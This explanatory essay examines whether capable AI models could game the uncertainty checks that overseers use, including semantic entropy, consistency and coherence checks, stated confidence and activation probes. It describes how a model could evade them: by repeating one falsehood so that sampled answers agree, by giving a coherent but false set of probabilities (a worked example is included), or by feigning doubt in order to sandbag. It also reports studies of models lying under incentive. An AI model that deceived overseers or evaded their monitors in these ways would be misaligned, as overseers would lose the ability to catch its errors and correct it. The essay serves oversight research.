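# Could a capable model game the uncertainty checks used to oversee it?

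## What uncertainty checks measure and what it would mean to game them

An uncertainty check flags an AI model's answer when the model seems unsure of it. Overseers use such checks to decide which answers a human should review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for content moderation. A large language model judges whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. A second, much simpler model then estimates how likely that judgement is to be right, using signals such as the probabilities behind the answer and the language model's stated confidence. The judgement stands if the estimate clears a threshold; otherwise, a human reviews the case. Reviewers catch some errors and waste some time on correct judgements, but nobody reviews a wrong judgement that clears the threshold.

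Suppose the model can detect that a video is hateful but answers that it is not, and puts nearly all its probability on that answer. The estimate is then high, so the video stays up. Bachar and colleagues built their system to catch ordinary moderation errors at the lowest cost, and did not design it to handle such a model.

Overseers have little choice but to sort answers in some such way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, argues that human oversight will cost too much to apply to every action of a very powerful model, so cheaper AI judges should do most of the oversight and ask for guidance when they are unsure. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) already apply a similar principle to agents in *LEASH*, where a small model operates a computer and hands over to Claude Opus 5 when the small model's internal states look more like those from its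 past failures than its past successes. With one small model, this arrangement completed 73.7% of tasks, against 72.9% for Opus alone, and cost 19% less because some of the work never reached Opus.

### Four kinds of check

The overseer measures sampling disagreement by asking the same question several times and calculating how much the answers differ. The best-known version, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer do not count as disagreement.

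A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to several related questions can all be true together. A model fails if it gives someone's birthday as 15 June and their star sign as Capricorn.

An overseer can measure stated confidence without extra tools by asking the model how sure it is. The model replies with a number or a phrase.

A confidence probe works on activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from the model's correct and incorrect answers and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then estimates whether a new answer is correct. A deception probe is the same sort of classifier trained on honest and deceptive answers, so it estimates whether an answer is deceptive, not whether it is correct.

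*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) sorts existing methods into internal probing, stated confidence and agreement between samples. Related-question tests appear more often in work on honesty and hallucination. Probing requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can query the model can run the other checks.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. This is an honest error with visible doubt, because the model does not know the date and its answer changes when the question is repeated. OATML, the Oxford machine-learning group behind semantic entropy, calls such answers confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models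 using semantic entropy*.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, so it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, which models also learn. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92, presumably because they are trained to predict correctness rather than variation.

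Models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the prompt in harmless ways and collected the resulting errors. The models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of those errors. Nobody had given them a reason to answer wrongly, so a confident false answer from a model that can answer correctly is weak evidence that the error was deliberate.

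A deliberate error is a wrong answer that a model gives on purpose when it could have given the right one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguished deliberate errors from ignorance by measuring models' beliefs separately from their statements. They established each model's belief with neutral questions, plus indirect ones for yes-or-no propositions, and then put the model in a situation that rewarded a falsehood. They counted a statement that contradicted the model's belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer honest errors, and a larger share of their remaining errors will be deliberate.

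Uncertainty checks were designed mainly to catch honest errors where the model shows doubt, though confidence probes partly cover confident mistakes too. OATML lists "deliberate" deception among the things semantic entropy will not catch. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's developers, said in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Research on deliberate underperformance has not filled the gap either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) lists techniques based on uncertainty or calibration among those it did not investigate.

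Still, a check can catch errors its designers didn't anticipate. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own deceptive answers were to be true, and the models often gave low probabilities.

### What gaming a check requires

A model can game a check only if it can produce the right answer, has an incentive to withhold it, and can affect the signal the overseer measures.

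Researchers can't observe a model's knowledge directly, so they test for it indirectly. Hazel H. (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under some rewording of the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gets the same statement right without those instructions. Both tests can mislead because context may change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give examples of prompts that seem to alter the model's belief, in which case its false answer matches what it believes.

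A model has a reason for its answer, in the sense used here, when it gives that answer because of what it will make the overseer believe. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, and a poker player bluffs to change an opponent's mind. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is closer to the dog than to the poker player. *Propensities Please* (2026) tries to give a model the poker player's kind of reason. In its test scenario, the model is told that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation will lead to modifications that stop it pursuing its goal.

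How much a model can influence the signal depends on the check. Stated confidence is text, so a model that can write a false answer can also write a false confidence level. Gaming sampling disagreement and consistency checks requires strategic consistency, which means giving the same false answer every time, or false answers that fit together. This may be hard for a model that is only avoiding the right answer, because separate samples share no memory. Asked for a birthday, it has 364 wrong dates to choose from and might name several. But a model whose goal is to convey one particular falsehood would repeat it anyway, and would pass without taking the check into account. It is least obvious how a model could influence probes, because it does not write its activations the way it writes an answer and would have to process the question differently.

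In its discussion of uncertainty estimation, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the general worry that a model may recognize that a judge is assessing it and therefore behave differently, even adversarially. AI systems often assume that their environment does not change.

A model can game an uncertainty check by hiding doubt so that a false answer passes, as in the moderation case, or by feigning doubt so that it looks ignorant. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* uses a setting of the second kind from Liars' Bench, a collection of lying tasks. In this setting, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows. When an overseer is only sorting answers for review, feigned doubt sends the answer to a human and mostly wastes their time. It does more damage when the overseer wants to find out what the model can do, because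 scattered, hesitant answers look like a lack of ability. This helps a model that is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability on a test).

### Failure without strategy

A check can also fail because training has changed the signal, without any strategy on the model's part. The signal is usually judged by its calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. They reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining, when it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. They explain this by saying that the pretraining objective pushes a model towards calibration. Later training doesn't necessarily do so, and most benchmarks reward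 a guess over "I don't know".

A model's confidence can be far from its actual accuracy. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished coding work on 100 tasks. They predicted success 73% of the time on average, but the true rate was 35%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, even within the same model family. It also found that the overconfident ones act on predictions they should hand to a human.

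Training may also change what a model treats as true. Asad and colleagues tested models that had learned to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers, on average, 84% and 87% likely to be correct. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models behave as though they believe the falsehood. If so, the models are not gaming the check, but an overseer who relies on stated confidence will still miss the errors.

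Good calibration does not rule out deliberate errors. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated on them, even if it made 20 of the 100 errors deliberately.

### How to score a detector

For example, a check might give each of nine answers a doubt score between 0 and 1. The four wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the five right ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the overseer reviews the four answers that score above it and catches three of the four errors. The fourth answer is a false positive, a right answer that the check flagged. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch every error, but the overseer would have to review eight of the nine answers.

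Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on bad cases and its accuracy on good cases. At the 0.55 threshold, it is the average of 3/4 and 4/5, or 0.775. A check that never flags anything gets 0.5, however rare the errors are. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, and it does not depend on a threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The nine answers make 20 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher doubt score in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.70.

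Suppose the wrong answer at 0.2 is a deliberate error and the other three are honest ones. For the honest errors alone, the AUROC is 13/15, or 0.87. For the deliberate error it is 1/5, or 0.20, which is worse than guessing. A published AUROC therefore describes the kinds of error in the test set and can be a poor guide to other kinds.

Performance also depends on the model being tested. When Asad and colleagues used low stated belief to identify unprompted deceptive answers, the AUROC on one benchmark was 0.88 for a Qwen model and 0.72 for a GLM model. The measured detection rate also depends on how the threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and the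 detection rate fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

### Model organisms

To test a detector on deliberate errors, researchers need errors they can confidently label as deliberate. One source is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known fault so that they can try detection methods on it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from researchers at Anthropic, makes the case for this approach. It describes organisms that range in realism from those that show only that a fault is possible to those that give evidence of how likely the fault is to arise when developers are trying to avoid it.

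The weak point is that the organism may not know its answers are false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concedes that its organisms, which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, may have been somewhere between poorly prompted models and scheming ones.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One underperforms on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in any other language. Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been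 told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the new organisms.

Cooney and colleagues point out a limit of these organisms. Verifying a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the method can only produce models whose lies are detectable in at least some setting. The researchers also did not train the organisms against the detectors, so the detectors lost most of their accuracy before anyone had tried to teach a model to influence the signal.

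## Asking the same question many times and measuring disagreement

Semantic entropy puts a number on how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone repeats the question.

### From ten answers to one number

In OATML's version, the overseer samples ten answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. It uses a temperature of 1, so the model picks each word with roughly the probability it assigns to that word. The overseer also takes one answer at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most likely words. It treats this as the model's real answer and uses the other ten only to estimate how certain the model is.

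The next step sorts the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together if the question asked for the capital of France. A second language model judges entailment, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. The sorting can wrongly separate compatible answers. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups, which made the model look unsure.

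The overseer then calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i. If the overseer can see the model's token probabilities, pᵢ is the total probability of the answers in the group, adjusted for length and rescaled so that the pᵢ sum to 1. Otherwise, pᵢ is the fraction of the ten answers that fall in the group. OATML found that the two versions performed about equally well, so the check also works on a model that returns only text. If H exceeds a threshold, the overseer reviews the answer.

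*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes a similar method, which samples several responses and tests whether they agree with a given statement. It offers five measures of agreement, ranging from shared word sequences to a language model's judgement. Like the counting version of semantic entropy, it needs no access to the model's internals. OATML's method for long answers splits a biography into separate claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, and measures how much the model's new answers to those questions vary.

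Semantic entropy works fairly well on ordinary errors. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from exact wording. The errors in that test included consistent mistakes, which the method is not suited to detect, so OATML treats the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. The models tested were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all far weaker than current models.

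### Why a settled falsehood looks like a settled truth

Suppose an overseer asks for the capital of Australia ten times and counts the answers.

| Ten answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 2 Melbourne, 1 Perth | 1.28 |
| 9 Sydney, 1 Canberra | 0.33 |
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

The first row shows a model that is guessing. Its four groups contribute 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 1.28 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The last two rows each have one group, with a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so both models score zero, even though one is right every time and the other is wrong every time.

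Neither more samples nor a better threshold would separate true answers that a model gives consistently from false ones it gives consistently. Once the answers are grouped, entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on what the answers mean. The same limit applies to any score that uses only the spread of a model's answers. To tell the two cases apart, the overseer needs other information about either the world or the model.

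OATML argues that lies, learned misconceptions and systematic failures of reasoning have different causes from arbitrary errors and need separate treatment. When the University of Oxford announced the method in June 2024, Farquhar said that AI failures are most dangerous when the system's bad behaviour is "confident and systematic". A capable model that deliberately deceives its overseer would fit that description.

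Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives a mathematical version of the argument. The analysis compares a model's probabilities, p_M, with those of a stronger reference model, p_O. For each word x that the model might write next, the gap between them is δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x). The average squared gap splits exactly into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

The first part is the square of the average gap, and the second measures how much the gap varies from word to word. The model's own entropy appears only in the first part, where it is subtracted from a quantity that depends on the reference model. Nobody can calculate the second part from the model's probabilities alone. The model's entropy can still be useful, because it can rise and fall with the gap. Chakrabarti found that the two moved together at the start of a fabrication, but that the entropy then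 fell by half within one word fragment, while the gap took three to five fragments to halve.

Chakrabarti tested how semantic entropy changes after a model makes a false claim. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a web-based check identified the unsupported claims. The analysis compared the first false claim in each run with the false claims that immediately followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858), but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Once a model has written something false, that text becomes part of the context for what it writes next, and its sampled continuations disagree less.

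The experiment shows that the check gets weaker as a model builds on an honest error in a long answer, with entropy falling by about a third. It did not test deliberate lies, but the check would probably weaken in the same way if a model lied early in a long answer, because its later claims would follow naturally from the lie.

### Mistakes that models repeat with confidence

Confident honest mistakes are the best available indication of how often the problem arises in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* sampled five answers per question on TruthfulQA, and semantic entropy scored 0.58. Average entropy was slightly higher for incorrect answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), but both figures were close to zero and their ranges overlapped heavily. In a second comparison, on four models, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. Probes that predict semantic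 entropy from activations avoid repeated sampling but have the same weakness.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers and judged answers that the researchers supplied. An overseer has to judge what the model itself writes. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard case for output-based checks. On three more ordinary question sets, the probability one Qwen model assigned to its answer being true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a classifier that read its activations. The researchers did not run semantic entropy on those sets, but the result suggests that a model's outputs lose most of their value as a warning when it has settled on the wrong answer and are quite informative otherwise.

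A model that has absorbed a misconception may not know the right answer at all. Simhi and colleagues collected errors that are closer to deliberate ones, because the model had first answered each question correctly six times out of six. Under everyday prompts, the models got roughly 4% to 11% of these questions wrong. They were highly certain in 9% to 43% of those errors, so they made confident errors on fewer than 5% of the questions.

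The percentage depends on how you measure certainty. With semantic entropy, the base version of Mistral-7B was certain in 11% of its errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in 20% on Natural Questions, which comes from real Google searches. The version trained to follow instructions was certain in 23% and 31%. This increase is worrying because overseers mostly deal with models trained this way. Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, weighting the two equally to avoid exaggerating the number of confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found a similar range of 10% to 40%. In that study, a 27-billion-parameter model was at least as certain of its errors as a 9-billion-parameter one from the same family.

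Some wrong answers stay the same each time the question is asked, so an overseer can't catch them by measuring disagreement. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In about 12% of the model's errors on a reading-comprehension set, all ten answers were identical. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often unanimous answers are wrong, and found that 44% were for Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese factual questions.

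Nothing in these experiments rewarded the models for repeating the same wrong answer. A model trying to convey a particular falsehood would have a reason to repeat it, so its errors should pass the check more often than honest mistakes do. In that sense, the figures for honest mistakes are a lower bound on how often such a model's errors would pass. The experiments did not test this inference, which applies only to a model that has settled on one falsehood.

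### The cost of strategic consistency

Ten samples from a model can agree on a wrong answer without any communication or prior plan, because they all come from the same weights and prompt. If those make a particular wrong answer highly probable in one sample, they make it equally probable in the others.

Random sampling still causes some variation. If a model gives one false answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all agree on it 35% of the time. At 0.99, they will all agree 90% of the time. The model may also pass the check without complete agreement. The nine-to-one split in the table scores 0.33, about a quarter of the score for guessing, and many thresholds would not flag it.

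Wrong answers are automatically consistent when a question has only one wrong answer. In the moderation example, the model has to say whether a video is hateful. If the true answer is "yes", every copy that avoids the truth has to say "no". Many oversight questions have this form, including whether a piece of code is safe or whether an action broke a rule.

When a model picks its lies at random, its entropy rises with the number of equally good falsehoods. A model that chose evenly among three wrong options would have an entropy of about 1.10 over many samples, close to that of the guessing model. Asked for a birthday, a model that chose evenly among the 364 wrong dates would usually give ten different dates in ten samples and score about 2.30, the highest possible score for that many samples. The check would flag it because it would look completely ignorant.

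One wrong answer is usually more plausible or familiar than the others, so copies of the same model will tend to favour it. Simhi and colleagues describe a Llama model that could correctly name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but answered "Arctic fox" under a different prompt. Li and colleagues observed identical wrong answers, which also suggests that models often converge on a single error without any attempt to do so. Deliberate errors are probably most likely to produce visible disagreement when the answer is an arbitrary date or quantity. Disagreement is also more likely if the model reasons at length before each answer, because each copy could then reason its way to a different falsehood.

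### Feigned disagreement

A model can also produce disagreement on purpose, without any coordination, by spreading its probability over several answers so that random sampling returns different ones. If reviewers had a fixed amount of time, many false alarms could leave them less of it for other answers.

In a test of ability, an entropy of 1.28 looks like ignorance whether the model is guessing or hiding what it knows. An overseer who knows the right answers can also check the model's accuracy, because a model that is guessing will sometimes be right. Ten random guesses at a question with four options all miss 6% of the time, so one question is weak evidence. The chance of guessing through a hundred such questions without a correct answer is less than one in a trillion. Semantic entropy misses this evidence because it ignores which group of answers is correct. Checking accuracy doesn't help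 either if a model that is hiding what it knows answers correctly about as often as chance would predict.

### Looking beneath the probabilities

Several groups of researchers have tried to make the check work on answers that don't vary. Ma and colleagues use the raw scores, called logits, that a model gives every word in its vocabulary before it chooses one. The model converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, which discards their overall level. With two possible words, logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. They argue that the level is informative because it tends to be higher when the model has had more training on similar material.

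Their measure, semantic energy, also groups answers by meaning. It then averages the negative logits of the words in each group, so that low energy indicates confidence. Two unanimous sets of answers can therefore get different scores. When all samples agreed, semantic entropy was always zero, so its AUROC was exactly 0.50. Ma and colleagues got between 0.59 and 0.67 with semantic energy in these cases, across two models and two sets of questions. Over all questions, including those where samples disagreed, semantic energy improved on semantic entropy by three to six percentage points.

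This is a real gain on honest errors, though 0.67 is still weak. There is less reason to expect a gain on deliberate errors, because semantic energy is meant to detect unfamiliar material and a deliberate error concerns something the model knows. The false answer might have unusual logits for some other reason, but the theory does not predict this. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that training does not directly control the level of the logits, which carries information only as a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize the network. An overseer would also need access to the logits, losing one of the main advantages of sampling.

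### Training the model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues change the model instead of the measure, either by fine-tuning it on several wordings of the same correct answer or by training it to prefer a varied set of wordings to a repetitive one. Although the training varied only the wording, the model's wrong answers also began to vary in meaning, much more than its right ones did. A plausible explanation is that the model only weakly favored its wrong answers over the alternatives, so training for variety was enough to make it give different ones.

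Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed. On NQ-Open, a set of search questions, the share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 33.7% before training to 19.0% afterwards. On the reading-comprehension set, it fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. The training did better than sampling with more randomness, but it sometimes reduced accuracy. The Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 69% to 61% after training on varied wordings, though the preference-based version avoided this loss.

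Training for variety might help expose a deliberate error if the model repeats the false answer out of habit. But if the model repeats it to mislead the overseer, the training gives it more ways to express the same falsehood and no reason to change the content. Li and colleagues tested only honest errors, so their results don't show which would happen. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead reward low entropy, which could make wrong answers more uniform.

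### Rewording the question

OATML suggests extending semantic entropy to reworded questions and counterfactual scenarios, and compares this to cross-examination. The overseer would then check whether the model's answer holds up when conditions change, instead of whether the model repeats itself under identical conditions.

Results from Simhi and colleagues suggest that rewording the question would catch many confident honest errors. They tested whether the same questions produced confident errors under different kinds of everyday prompt. When they measured certainty with semantic entropy, the overlap between two prompt types averaged 13% to 27%, depending on the model, where 100% would mean identical sets of questions. Most confident errors under one prompt were therefore not confident errors under another. But the overlap was only 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors, so confident errors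 were considerably more likely to recur when the prompt changed. This means rewording is least effective on the errors that repeated sampling also misses.

Whether rewording exposes a deliberate error depends on what triggers the error. Some model organisms give false answers only when a particular cue appears, so a rewording that removed the cue would reveal the right answer. For example, the organism from Cooney and colleagues underperforms on mathematics in English, and translating the question would expose it. But a model that lies because of the question's subject could give the same false answer each time, because it would detect the subject in any wording. If an answer survives rewording, the overseer can rule out some accidental errors and some crude triggers, but learns little about a model that responds to the question's meaning.

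### Comparing with a different model

The remaining option is to ask a second model the same question. This adds information that repeated sampling lacks, because the second model's answers don't come from the first one's probabilities. Chakrabarti's experiments show that this information can be useful. Where a model and its reference disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti adjusted the model's word probabilities so that the gap between the two varied less but kept the same average. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models.

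Simhi and colleagues tested three models of similar size from different developers. When two of the models both knew the answer to a question, they seldom both got it wrong. The overlap between their errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. These results suggest that a second model would contradict most honest errors of this kind.

Their figures for shared knowledge are more relevant to deliberate errors. For any two of the models, the questions that both knew made up about 82% of those that at least one knew on TriviaQA, and about 64% on Natural Questions. Since the models knew similar numbers of answers, each knew roughly 90% of what the other knew on TriviaQA and 78% on Natural Questions. A deliberate error always concerns a question that the model can answer, so an honest second model of similar ability would know the right answer in most cases. The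 two would then disagree, even if the first model gave the same wrong answer every time.

That makes comparison with a second model the most promising of these repairs against strategic consistency, but the second model must be honest, or at least have no reason to tell the same lie. The two models also must not share the same misconceptions or goals, which they might if they come from the same developer, since they may share data and training methods. The low overlap between errors was found in models that were not trying to mislead anyone, and we can't assume it holds for models that are.

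The second model must also be able to answer the question. Based on the figures above, it could not answer 10% to 22% of the questions that the first model could, and many of the resulting disagreements would be false alarms. That share grows if the second model is much weaker. If only the most capable model can answer a question, an honest weaker model would contradict a correct answer about as often as a false one.

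## Checking whether answers to related questions fit together

An overseer who has no trustworthy second model can still run a consistency check on the first by asking it related questions.

### Finding errors without knowing the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to find mistakes in models that know more than their examiners. In their method, the examiner starts with a rule that true answers must follow. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, rewording a question must not change the answer, and the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall from one year to the next. The examiner then searches for questions where the model's answers break the rule. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, although it doesn't show which.

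Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, rates equivalent positions consistently. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

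Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9% of question pairs, and Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, on 58.8% of question sets. Telling the model to also consider the opposite question reduced strong negation violations to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model can therefore get better at following one rule without becoming more consistent in general.

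### Newer forecasters

Models newer than GPT-4 also break the rules, especially when each question is asked in a separate conversation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten rules, including ones for "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. They counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation rule on 58% of the pairs they built from questions on forecasting sites.

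Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various overlapping ranges, with one question per conversation. Inconsistency between answers varied about a hundredfold across the models. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent, gave some incompatible answers, although 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats. Repeated sampling would have missed most of these errors because the model gave the same incompatible answers each time.

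The inconsistencies nearly disappear when a model sees the related questions together. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in one query, the remaining violations were about as small as rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on related questions, both in separate conversations and within one conversation. Across separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one out of 30. The paper concludes that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting shared view that would keep their answers consistent across separate conversations.

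Consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their 15 models, and Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. This makes consistency an attractive substitute for accuracy when nobody knows the outcomes yet. But nobody had given these models a reason to forecast badly, and the correlation may not hold for a model that has one.

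### A coherent set of false answers

A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution could have produced all of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets against them guarantees a profit. A set of bets that does is called a Dutch book.

Suppose an overseer asks how likely a software update is to contain a serious flaw, and how likely it is not to. A confused forecaster answers 0.6 to both. Someone could then sell it two contracts at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the update has a serious flaw and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the forecaster fails the check because it would spend $1.20 to get back $1.

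A deceptive forecaster believes that A has a probability of 0.8. It says 0.3 for A, 0.7 for not-A and 0.1 for A-and-B. The contracts on A and not-A now cost exactly $1 together, so selling both earns nothing. The answer for A-and-B is fine too, since it is no higher than the answer for A. All three answers fit a single distribution:

| Possible outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Flawed and late | 0.1 |
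| Flawed and on time | 0.2 |
| Not flawed | 0.7 |

The forecaster can use the same distribution to answer further questions. If the overseer asks how likely the update is to be late given that it is flawed, the forecaster can answer 0.1/0.3, or one in three, and pass the check again.

Paleka and colleagues' score gives the same verdicts. For a probability p for an event and q for its opposite, the score is

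V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The confused forecaster scores 0.041, about four times the failure threshold. For the deceptive forecaster, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1, so the score is zero.

The check even ranks these two forecasters in the wrong order. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If 0.8 is the right probability for A, the expected scores over A and not-A are as follows:

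| Forecaster | A | Not-A | Inconsistency (V) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Confused | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.26 |
| Deceptive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.41 |

Andrews and Sarkar prove that their measure, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, equals the largest change in any one answer needed to reach the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The measure does not depend on how far that set is from the truth. In their example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

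A forecaster's answers can also easily be made more coherent without adding knowledge. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten consistency rules. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a simple correction that moves a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities to a nearby consistent set. The correction removed every violation they measured but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

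Developers may soon train for coherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty for incoherent probabilities and cites earlier work in which training made models more coherent. Such training could be good for honest forecasting, but it would make passing a coherence check less informative, because a deceptive model trained the same way would also be more likely to pass.

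### Looking for consistency inside the model

If a model's statements can be coherent and false, perhaps its activations still contain what it knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find that knowledge by its consistency. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A small classifier reads the model's activations on each version and gives the probability that the version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Nobody tells the classifier the right answers. Training only makes it minimize

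[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over many questions. The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term stops the classifier from satisfying this by saying 0.5 to everything.

Contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model held up, at 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them. It therefore seemed able to recover a model's knowledge even when the model's output was false.

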